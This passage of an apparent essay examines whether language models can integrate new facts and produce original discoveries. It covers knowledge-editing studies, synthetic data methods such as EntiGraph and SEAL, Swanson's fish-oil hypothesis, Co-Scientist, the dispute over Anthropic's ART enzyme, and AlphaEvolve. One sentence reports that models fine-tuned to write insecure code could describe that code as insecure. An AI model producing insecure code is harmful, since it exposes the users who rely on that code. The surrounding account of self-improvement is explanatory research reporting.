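One explanation is that a model works through its layers in order, so it can't use the first fact to look up the second if the first is stored in too late a layer. Balesni and colleagues forced the first facts into the early layers of Llama 3 8B and the second into later ones, but this didn't help. Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document. It also rose, to about 20%, when only the first fact was invented and the second was one the model had learned in its original training, such as who created a real programming language.

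The same-document result is discouraging for anyone hoping for original knowledge. Two facts usually appear in the same document because someone already saw that they were related, but a discovery requires combining facts that nobody has put together.

In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B to change facts they had learned, for example by making someone a citizen of Japan, and then asked who the head of state of that person's country was. The models recalled the new fact 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 51–54% for their original facts. Shi then examined the middle layers, where the model starts to look up the second fact, and found that the internal state representing "the country she is a citizen of" still resembled the old country more often than Japan. Fine-tuning had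 taught the model to output the word "Japan" at the end of its processing but had left the earlier stages unchanged.

When Shi replaced that one internal state with the state the original model has when it processes text about Japan, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions roughly doubled in Qwen2.5-7B, so the model could still make the second hop. The three models scored 62–71% with a training method that targets this internal state from the start, which is higher than they scored with facts they had already learned. This is a single preprint on small models, but it gives a concrete reason why a model can reproduce a fact without being able to use it.

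Larger models also improve slowly at reasoning without writing out their steps. *Think Fast* (2026) compared 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and found that the best could complete tasks of just over three minutes half the time. That length has doubled about every 373 days. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent gap between recalling facts and combining them.

This matters less in everyday use than it might seem, because current models normally reason in writing. Once a model writes "Ashdown ointment is mostly veltrine; veltrine melts at 41 °C", both facts are in its prompt and it can easily combine them. But it writes this only after somebody asks about the ointment. Nothing in the experiments suggests that a model that has just learned the melting point will infer what else has changed without being asked.

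### Changing one fact and keeping the rest

If veltrine's melting point corrects an earlier value, integrating it also means updating everything that depended on the old one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark for this, called RippleEdits, and tested knowledge editing methods, which alter a model to change one stored fact.

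*RIPPLECOT* (2024) lists the six kinds of test. For veltrine, logical generalization would cover the freezing point. Two kinds of composition cover chains that continue from the new value and chains that reach it through another subject, such as the ointment. Subject aliasing checks that the change also holds under veltrine's catalogue number. The last two kinds check that nothing else changed. Preservation would check the melting point of veltrine's second crystal form, if it has one, and relation specificity would check veltrine's colour.

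Cohen and colleagues found that prominent editing methods often missed the changes that a new fact implies. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. *RIPPLECOT* reports that models do worst on the two-hop tests, while *ChainEdit* (2025) describes logical generalization as the hardest. Editing methods have not improved much on two-hop questions since. CaKE, which Shi describes as the strongest method that edits weights, trains on practice questions that another model writes for each edit. It scored 27–34% on Shi's two-hop questions, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

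Damage to a model's other knowledge is at least as serious. Neural networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes weights that old knowledge depends on and so degrades that knowledge. Shi measured this by asking the edited models questions they had answered correctly before the edit.

| Model after plain fine-tuning | Still correct on the same relation for other subjects | Still correct on unrelated facts |
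|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 83% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 75% |

In the example, a model that learns veltrine's melting point this way could lose more than half of the other melting points it had right. Shi's own method keeps 46–66% of them. Adding a note to an external store does not change the other notes.

### Inferring what no document states

The results so far suggest that fine-tuned models only repeat what they were trained on, but one well-known experiment is evidence against this. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction of an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", from known cities. The place was Paris, but no single statement was enough to identify it. The researchers also left out all known cities within 2,000 km and added noise to the distances. Across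 five such hidden cities, the fine-tuned models named the right one 56% of the time when asked directly, without writing out any reasoning. They could also pick out the local food under the same condition.

GPT-3.5 did similar things with numbers. After training on single inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, it could often write the function's definition, and it could run simple functions backwards. After training on individual coin flips, it gave usable evidence of whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a difference that takes more than a hundred flips to detect with confidence. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both attempted. Of all these experiments, these tasks with numbers come closest to the last item on the veltrine list, inferring the number from scattered notes.

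Fine-tuning worked better on these tasks than putting examples in the prompt. Treutlein and colleagues caution that they picked the tasks to show the effect, allowed at most 200 examples in the prompt, and did not let the models reason in writing.

The successes also involved concepts the model already had. Paris, for example, was already in the model, along with its country and its food, so training only had to attach a new label to it. This fits the finding by Balesni and colleagues that models combine a new fact with an old one more easily than with another new one. When the hidden structure was less familiar, such as an unnamed mixture of two functions, performance was above the baseline but poor.

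*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts how work in 2025 extended the result. Models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that the code they write is insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century bird names started to act as if it lived in the 19th century. So training sometimes makes a model draw conclusions from many scattered examples, but developers can't yet choose which conclusions it draws.

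### Working out the consequences before storing them

If a model doesn't draw the consequences of a fact after learning it, developers can have it write out those consequences and then train on that text. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did this on a large scale in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, using a method called EntiGraph.

The researchers started with 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. For each document, a language model lists the entities in it (people, places and concepts). A program then takes these entities two or three at a time, and the language model writes a new text about how they are related, with the original document in its prompt to discourage invention. A document with 50 entities has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triplets, enough for thousands of different texts. For a chemistry handbook, one text might relate veltrine to Ashdown ointment, and another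 might relate the ointment to heat. GPT-4-turbo produced 455 million tokens this way, about 350 times the length of the originals, and the researchers continued training Llama 3 8B on them.

Yang and colleagues then asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the documents, without access to the text. It achieved 80% of the improvement it would have got from having the documents available. Training on the original documents, or on repeated paraphrases of them, did far worse, and Yang and colleagues attribute the paraphrases' poor results to a lack of diversity. When the model could also search the documents, the trained version beat the untrained one, so what it learned in training complements search. But accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each doubling of the text adds only the same gain.

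EntiGraph uses a fixed recipe and a stronger model as the writer. Self-Adapting Language Models, or SEAL, makes the model its own writer and trains it to write better. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call each piece of training data that the model writes for itself a self-edit. For a new passage, the procedure is:

1. The model reads the passage and writes several candidate self-edits, each a list of implications. For the veltrine paper, one candidate might include "veltrine is solid at body temperature".
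2. A program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each candidate.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers train the original model on the candidate whose copy improved the most, so that it writes more self-edits of that kind.

Steps 2 and 3 teach the model facts, and step 4 teaches it how to prepare facts for itself. When the model answered questions about Wikipedia passages, its accuracy was 33.5% after fine-tuning on the raw passage and 47.0% after fine-tuning on SEAL's self-edits. The self-edits also worked better than text that GPT-4.1, a much larger model, wrote for the same purpose.

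The reward comes from outside the model, since people wrote the questions and the correct answers. For a compound that nobody has studied, someone would have to supply such questions first. Grading each candidate also requires a round of fine-tuning, which is a lot of computing for one page of notes. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL that uses Qwen3-8B, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that collects new data. In both studies, self-edits can specify only training text and training settings.

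SEAL is also prone to forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues applied self-edits for one passage after another, accuracy on the earlier passages declined. A system that is supposed to build on what it learned earlier needs to retain it.

### A store that the system rewrites

Fine-tuning badly damages old knowledge, so it makes sense to leave the weights alone and improve the store instead. *Recursa* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Alibaba that does this. Its store consists of text: instructions, "skills" (guides to particular kinds of task, which the model loads when needed) and memories of past failures.

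Recursa starts by reading the material of a new field, writing a linked guide to it and practising on tasks it makes up. It then attempts real training tasks, gets feedback, diagnoses its failures and edits its guides. It retries the affected tasks, along with a sample of those it had already passed, and keeps an edit only if it fixes failures without causing new ones. Several copies do this in parallel on different topics, and another merges their edits. The same language model plays every role, so the system has no stronger model to learn from.

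Zhu and colleagues tested Recursa on the files of a fictional law firm, which comprised 9,288 documents with about 108 million tokens. They used 150 tasks for learning and held back 100 for testing. A test task counted as a success only if the answer met every criterion on its marking scheme. The success rate rose from 30% to 55% with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, and from 35% to 46% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

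Nearly all of the gain was on the training tasks. With DeepSeek, reading the files and practising made searches a fifth to a quarter cheaper but raised the success rate on the held-back tasks only from 30% to 33%. With Qwen, that rate fell by one percentage point. One of the tasks asks for the firm's most recent signed merger agreement with a "no-shop" covenant, which stops the seller from seeking other buyers. Before learning, Qwen accepted only clauses with "No-Shop" in the heading and chose the wrong agreement. Afterwards it also searched for "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what each clause restricted, and found a later deal. This is a real improvement in integration, because the system now connects a question to documents that use different words for the same thing, although any junior lawyer at the firm would know to make that connection.

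The headline scores should be treated with some caution because another language model did the marking, and the researchers revised 46 criteria they judged faulty, which raised most scores by up to four points. They also produced five successive versions of the store with DeepSeek and reported the second. The first scored higher on the training tasks (51.3% against 48.7%) but lower on the held-back ones (48% against 55%). With only 100 held-back tasks, some of that difference may be luck. If the later versions had been clearly better, the researchers would presumably have reported one of them, so the gains seem to have levelled off after a round or two.

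Something like forgetting can also happen with stored text. When a single copy of Qwen did all the learning, its success rate on the training tasks fell from 37.3% to 30% over five rounds of edits.

### Consequences of a false fact

All of these methods assume the new fact is true. But impurities usually lower a compound's melting point, so the chemists may have measured 41 °C because their sample was impure, and pure veltrine may melt at 48 °C. A system that integrated the 41 °C figure perfectly would then give wrong but mutually consistent answers about the freezing point, the Fahrenheit value and the ointment in the hot car.

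Current models often accept false input. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested frontier models on questions where the prompt pointed to a false answer. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the true answer 50% of the time and the prompt's answer 40% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the prompt's answer 82% of the time. Larger Qwen3 base models learned better from examples in the prompt but were also easier to mislead. There is no simple fix, because a model that always answered from memory would also ignore valid corrections in the prompt.

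The checks inside these systems don't show whether the source is correct either. EntiGraph keeps its texts close to the source documents, SEAL's reward measures whether the model can answer questions about the passage, and Recursa links its notes to the firm's files. If the source gives a melting point of 41 °C for veltrine, all of these checks will favour that figure. Someone has to purify a fresh sample and heat it to find out whether the figure is right.

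## Can joining separate published findings produce a scientific discovery?

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published the hypothesis that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers and toes turn white and numb in the cold because the small blood vessels close up. He had reached it without seeing a patient or running an experiment, and nobody had published it before.

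His evidence came from two groups of articles. One group of 25 showed that fish oil changes the blood, for example by making it less viscous and its platelets less likely to clump. The other, of 34, gave reasons to think that such changes might ease Raynaud's. No citation or other bibliographic clue connected the groups, so a specialist could have read everything in either field without coming across the idea.

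Swanson's reasoning has the form A–B–C: A affects B, B affects C, so A may affect C. Researchers now call the general approach literature-based discovery. Starting from a disease, it goes like this:

1. Choose a disease, C, and collect the papers on it.
2. List the bodily changes, B, that those papers connect with the disease. For Raynaud's they include thick blood, sticky platelets and vessels that constrict too readily.
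3. Search the rest of medicine for substances, A, that push any of these changes in the helpful direction.
4. Strike out every A that some paper already connects with C.
5. Read both sets of papers to see whether the chain makes medical sense, and propose a test of whatever survives.

Doctors at Albany Medical College ran such a test, a double-blind trial in which they randomly assigned 32 Raynaud's patients to take either twelve fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), by Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah, reports that fish oil improved tolerance to cold and delayed attacks, but only in patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease. Swanson cited an early report of the trial to support his main point, that related literatures which don't interact are "potential sources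 of new knowledge".

The trial was small, and it isn't clear that Swanson's paper prompted it. The doctors' stated reason was that these fatty acids help blood vessels respond to a poor blood supply, so they may have got the idea from research on fish oil alone. That wouldn't make his hypothesis any less correct, but doctors might have found the treatment without it.

### How candidate links multiply

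A computer can carry out the first four steps for every disease at once, but nearly everything it produces will be worthless. An index of 30,000 medical terms yields 30,000 × 29,999 ÷ 2 pairs, or about 450 million, and doubling the number of terms would quadruple the number of pairs.

Requiring a shared B removes surprisingly few of them. If each term has published links to 300 others, then 4.5 million pairs are already linked and about 445 million are not. With the links scattered at random, two terms share 300 × 300 ÷ 30,000 = 3 intermediate terms on average, and about 95% of pairs share at least one. That leaves more than 420 million candidates. (Real links cluster by subject, so the true share would be lower, but a few very common terms, such as "inflammation", connect almost everything.)

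If one candidate in 100,000 were both true and useful, there would be about 4,200 good ideas. That rate is made up, but it isn't obviously too low. An excellent filter that kept 90% of the good ideas and threw out 99% of the rest would leave about 3,800 good ideas among 4.2 million bad ones, or roughly one in 1,100. Testing them would take about 1,100 clinical trials for each success, which is more than anyone could run.

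A link inferred by joining separate findings can be wrong for several reasons. Salt and stage fright both raise blood pressure, but knowing about salt doesn't help explain stage fright. A real effect can be too weak to matter, or another effect can cancel it. If no paper connects two topics, someone may have tested the link, found nothing, and never published.

A useful system therefore has to pick out the few links that deserve an experiment. This is harder than generating links, as Boden predicted for machine creativity in general.

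### A question the laboratory had already answered

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that uses language models to pick promising hypotheses. Google first presented it in February 2025. A scientist states a research goal in plain language. Several agents (copies of the Gemini model with different instructions) then search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rewrite the better ones. The hypotheses also compete in a tournament, where they gain or lose rating points as chess players do. Because the system works from text it has retrieved, it largely avoids the trouble models have joining facts stored in their weights.

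Across 203 research goals, the ratings kept rising as the system used more computing time. Gottweis and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but the system judges the tournament itself, so rising ratings show only that it rates its later ideas higher. Giving the reviewing agent a search tool did more for quality in one respect, by stopping the system from generating hypotheses that looked new but were implausible.

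The most famous test concerned how stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs spread among bacterial species. They are found in some bacterial chromosomes, can move to other cells, and may help to spread antibiotic resistance. They build their own protein shell but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to attach to the next cell. A phage tail usually fits only a few kinds of bacteria, yet the same cf-PICIs turn up in many species.

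José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already discovered that certain genetic elements pick up tails from different phages, and that each kind of tail lets them into different bacteria. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that an AI hypothesis can take decades to validate, so they gave Co-Scientist a question whose answer had taken years of experiments and was still unpublished. Co-Scientist correctly proposed that the elements interact with diverse phage tails.

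The result looked less striking once New Scientist reported, in *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, that the system had been given a 2023 paper by the same group on how these elements steal phage tails. At the time, the group thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine.

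The system went one step beyond the 2023 paper, and that step involved dropping a restriction that the experts had believed in. Kekulé became famous for dropping such a restriction. But New Scientist suggests that the system may simply have missed the restriction in its case, which would mean it hadn't recognized that the restriction was unnecessary.

The comparison of speeds also needs care. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* says the group had been thinking about the topic for over ten years, while its later article *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* says the system needed only days. The group spent much of those years finding out which question to ask and then proving the answer, and Co-Scientist did neither. Still, according to the blog post *Google AI* (2025), the team said that having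 the hypothesis at the start would have saved years of work.

The forum post *sparks of original thought* quotes Penadés as saying that the system offered four other hypotheses, that all of them made sense, and that his team had never considered one of them and was now working on it. That hypothesis got less attention than the answer that made the news, but it may be more interesting. If it proves correct, it will be a much better example of original knowledge, because nobody in the laboratory had thought of it before the system did.

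### Drugs tested on cells

In other tests of Co-Scientist, the experiments came after the hypothesis. Gottweis and colleagues asked it to find new uses for approved drugs, a task close to Swanson's original problem but with a much smaller list. They gave it 2,300 drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs.

The researchers chose to do laboratory work on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer that often returns after treatment. Cancer specialists received the system's thirty top-ranked candidates and selected five to start with, including binimetinib, pacritinib and the cholesterol drug cerivastatin. The researchers then ran tests on four leukaemia cell lines, representing different subtypes, and one line of other cells for comparison. Several of the system's proposals, both single drugs and combinations, selectively killed leukaemia cells at concentrations realistic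 in patients.

This provides some confirmation, but people were involved in every stage. The specialists favoured drugs that earlier laboratory work suggested might be relevant to this leukaemia. That is sensible for finding a treatment, but it steers the choice away from the most original ideas. Many compounds kill cancer cells in a dish, so to know how much Co-Scientist contributed, one would need the success rate of drugs that the same specialists had picked without it.

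Tests on cells in a dish also can't detect most of what can go wrong in a person. Bayer withdrew cerivastatin worldwide in 2001 because of deaths from muscle breakdown. Gottweis and colleagues describe their experiments as a viability check that doesn't replace the usual preclinical and clinical studies.

In a second project, scientists asked the system for ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. They wanted targets among the chemical changes that switch genes on or off without altering the DNA. PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* reports that the published data were based on a single prompt. Drugs aimed at the suggested targets reduced scarring in organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. But *Google AI* relays the writer David Gerard's objection that researchers had already studied these drugs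 for liver fibrosis. If he is right, the hypothesis failed Swanson's fourth step, even though the experiments confirmed it.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) describes Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Robin combines agents that search the literature with agents that analyse data, and it revises its hypotheses using the results of each experiment. Its developers used it on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. One compound did well in a first round of tests on retinal cells, and Robin used the results to propose ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that works in a similar way and did better than the first compound. Humans did the laboratory work. This loop isn't closed, because the second hypothesis depended on new measurements from the first round.

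### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen thesis

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* presented the first results from the company's new biology laboratory. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeated DNA. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models could find similar patterns.

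The company's biologists asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents then searched a DNA database for 21 hours. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that the search narrowed more than 200,000 possible enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, then to around 20 for close examination. In one of these, an agent noticed regularly spaced repeats next to the enzyme's gene. Anthropic named the system ART.

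According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme in ART, and Anthropic claimed novelty for the repeats and for an additional protein of unknown function. The agents searched raw sequences for a pattern that nobody had remarked on, whereas Swanson joined conclusions that other people had written down.

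To check the finding, Anthropic's scientists went back to a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA in bacteria during infection by a phage called SA1. Anthropic's scientists found many small RNA molecules that came from the repeats. They then put the repeat region into *E. coli* and saw small RNAs again. As Perfil reports, they have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses these RNAs, and nobody knows what ART does. No independent scientists had reviewed the preprint when Anthropic announced it.

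A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same system for four years. He also said the team had shared its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first saw the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs more than a year ago, using the same 2022 data set. He had also uploaded drafts of his thesis and manuscripts to Claude.

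Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre says in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that people supplied more prior knowledge and direction than the company's account suggests.

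This point has some merit. Choosing reverse transcriptases was already a large hint, since biologists have found many odd bacterial defence systems around them. According to Scripps News, Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his laboratory's website that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He added that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. But the choice of enzyme family still left 200,000 genes to examine.

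The shared data set is weaker evidence of copying than it appears. Anyone who found these repeats would want to know whether cells make RNA from them, and would look for public data on a phage that carries them. There may not be many such data sets.

Rerunning the search couldn't easily settle the matter, because Mestre has worked with Claude for three years and a model from before his first upload would probably be too weak to do it. Anthropic's training records would be better evidence, if outsiders could inspect them.

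If his account is accurate and nothing leaked, ART was new to Claude, but Mestre's group had already found it and Anthropic was the first to publish it. If his drafts did reach the model in training, ART may not have been new even to Claude.

### Who made the discovery?

People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether to call the result a discovery. On one view, a connection that nobody had noticed becomes new knowledge as soon as someone confirms it, and whoever noticed it deserves the credit. Swanson held roughly this view. On the other view, the connection is only a guess, and the discovery happens in the laboratory or the clinic. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* leans this way when it warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready for testing for a broader scientific discovery. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London also leans this way, saying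 in a CNN article carried by Scripps News that most of the work lies between an "interesting pattern" and "useful knowledge".

| Case | If noticing the connection is the discovery | If the experiments are the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Fish oil for Raynaud's | Swanson made it in 1986, and the trial confirmed it for the primary form | The Albany doctors made it |
| cf-PICIs and phage tails | Penadés's group made it, and Co-Scientist found it again | Penadés's group made it, and Co-Scientist made none |
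| Leukaemia drugs | Co-Scientist shares it with the specialists, but only for cells in a dish | The laboratory team learned something about cells, and nobody has found a treatment |
| ART | Whoever first saw the repeats made it, which on Mestre's account was his group | So far it amounts to some small RNAs |

Astronomers credit Le Verrier with discovering Neptune although he never looked for it through a telescope, so they evidently don't reserve discovery for whoever makes the observation. They give him no credit for Vulcan, a nonexistent planet he predicted by the same kind of reasoning, so the reasoning isn't enough either. A connection between published findings may be correct, but until someone tests it, nobody can tell it apart from the millions that aren't.

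A connection that passes a test deserves more credit the further it narrowed the search. Picking the right gene out of 200,000 is a large contribution when each candidate would take weeks to study. Suggesting a drug that several groups have already tried contributes very little, even if the experiment works. Finkelstein similarly says that AI is good at quickly following a very large number of unproductive paths, which students would find too tedious.

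By this standard, joining published findings can produce original knowledge, and Swanson's case is close to a clear example, though a human did the joining. The AI cases are less clear. Co-Scientist's answer about phage tails was correct but not new, the leukaemia drugs it proposed have passed only an early test, and ART has a disputed history and no known function. AI systems have also joined distant branches of mathematics, where a proof can establish correctness without laboratory work. For ART, researchers still have to test whether the enzyme copies those small RNAs into DNA and, if it does, find out what the phage gains.

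## How do search and checking take a system beyond its training examples?

Biologists will probably need months of experiments to find out what ART does, but a computer can find out in seconds who won a game of chess or how well a program performs. When tests are that quick, a system can still make progress even if it is wrong nearly every time. It can propose variations on what it has, test them, keep the ones that pass, and vary those again.

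In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell called this "blind variation and selective retention" and proposed it as the general form of creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) traces the idea to a book Alexander Bain published in 1855, four years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton (2013) describes an idea by how likely it is to come up, how useful it turns out to be, and how much anyone knew about its usefulness beforehand. A search is blind when that prior knowledge is missing, even if the search isn't random. For example, someone who tries the keys on a ring in order is searching blindly if nothing indicates which key will fit.

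Most human guesses are better informed than that. *The Principle of Blind Variation* attributes the knowledge behind them to earlier trial and error. If so, a language model makes unusually well-informed guesses, because its training text records much of what people kept from centuries of trial and error.

Gabora (2013) objects that each sketch an artist makes changes the criteria for judging the next, so the artist isn't selecting among competing sketches. That seems a fair criticism of Campbell's theory as an account of painting, but it applies much less to a system whose test stays the same throughout.

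### What the verifier adds

Suppose one in a thousand of a generator's proposals passes a test. Learning that a particular proposal passed provides about ten bits of information (log₂ 1,000), while learning that one failed provides about a thousandth of a bit, because failure was already expected. This information comes from the verifier, without which the generator would have no way to tell the success from the 999 failures.

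Ten bits is very little information, but the gains add up if the system can build on partial success. A lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has ten billion combinations. If it gives no sign until all ten dials are right, a thief needs about five billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a hundred tries are always enough. A graded score from a verifier helps in the same way as the clicks, so it is usually much more useful than a pass-or-fail result.

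The kind of information a system gains from checking depends on the verifier. An experiment can supply facts about the world that the system could not have deduced. A scoring program only computes, so the data processing inequality still holds, but a system with limited time learns something new from the score.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the cleanest example because it had no human games to learn from. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The system then improves them by playing against itself:

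1. In each position, a search explores about 800 continuations. It favours moves that the network considers probable and moves that have turned out well so far in the search.
2. The system picks a move, usually one that the search visited often.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit counts and its estimates come closer to the actual result.

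The search therefore corrects the network's initial estimates of which moves are good, and the result of the game corrects its evaluation of positions. The improved network then makes the next search better.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess this way for nine hours and 44 million games. AlphaZero then won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Grandmasters studied its games and adopted some of its strategies, such as pushing a rook's pawn far up the board to cramp the opponent's king.

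The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, but the finished network is large. Finzi and colleagues treat it as another example, like the gliders in rule 54, of structure produced by computation.

Chess is unusually convenient because its rules are complete and a checkmate is indisputable. To use the same loop on open problems, researchers need a generator that can propose something more general than a move, and a program is a good candidate.

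### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In 2023 DeepMind published FunSearch, which uses a language model to write new versions of programs. A user supplies a scoring program and a program skeleton with one function to improve. The system shows the model a few of the better versions found so far and asks for another, then runs the new version and stores it with its score.

FunSearch's best-known result concerns a generalisation of the card game Set, in which players look for three cards that fit a rule. In the ordinary deck of 81 cards, the largest collection without such a triple has 20 cards. Each card stands for a point in four dimensions, and mathematicians also study how large such a collection can be in higher dimensions. In eight dimensions, the largest known collection had 496 points until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

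Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its successor, which works as follows:

1. A person supplies a complete program, which may be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results.
2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs as inspiration.
3. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or papers.
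4. A language model proposes edits, each one a passage of code to find and another to put in its place.
5. The system applies the edits and runs the new program, on easy tests first so that hopeless versions drop out early.
6. It adds the new program and its scores to the database and returns to step 2.

FunSearch could change only 10 to 20 lines of Python and needed millions of samples from its language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. AlphaEvolve also does better with stronger language models, whereas FunSearch gained nothing from larger ones.

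The database keeps separate populations and preserves good programs of different kinds, because a system that always chose the top-scoring program as the parent would soon be refining a single idea. Novelty search goes further and rewards difference itself. Novikov and colleagues also found that scoring programs on several measures often helped even when they cared about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures give the model more varied ideas.

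One experiment tested whether building on earlier results matters by giving the model the same starting program every time instead of its best results so far. Performance was clearly worse on both problems tested.

### Forty-eight multiplications

The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer and that could, like Strassen's, be applied again to blocks. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers. (DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had got down to 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.)

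AlphaEvolve started with a standard numerical search program and improved it through 15 rounds of edits. The improved program, rather than the language models themselves, found the 48 products. One edit added random noise so that the search would explore more widely. Another penalised entries that were not close to whole or half numbers. This mattered because the scoring function rounds the entries and then checks whether the scheme is exactly right.

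Using 48 multiplications instead of 49 saves only about 2%, but the saving compounds when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. It reaches 19% for matrices with about a million rows, which take ten levels of blocks. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts the number of operations for N×N matrices at roughly N^2.792, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. Theorists know methods with much lower exponents, but these are useless for matrices of any practical size. The 48-multiplication method is new and correct, but so far it has been valuable mainly for settling an old question.

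AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, where it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Many of the improvements were small. In 11 dimensions, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, up from the record of 592. For a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, it lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

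People supplied the scoring functions and also helped choose the problems. Most of the discoveries were on problems that the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested, and the two also advised on how to state them.

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another program sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is literally self-improvement, but a weak form of it. Ten successive gains of 1% would cut training time by less than 10%, and Novikov and colleagues say each round of feedback takes months. In Turing's analogy of an atomic pile, this is well below the critical size needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

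People would have found some of the results anyway. For example, AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a chip design, but other software later in the design process found the same improvement independently.

Researchers have since improved on some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results. Within about a month, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave a version of the 4×4 method that doesn't need complex numbers. It also converted AlphaEvolve's complex-valued scheme for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix into one that uses ordinary fractions. On a problem about sums and differences of sets of whole numbers, AlphaEvolve had raised a bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584. Before the end of May 2025, Robert Gerbicz published a construction that raised it by slightly more, to 1.173.

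The method has spread too. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve, to look for grids of zeros and ones with as many ones as possible and no forbidden pattern. Google now offers AlphaEvolve to customers. They must supply code that already works and the measures for judging it, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*.

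### Does reward add abilities or only make them more likely?

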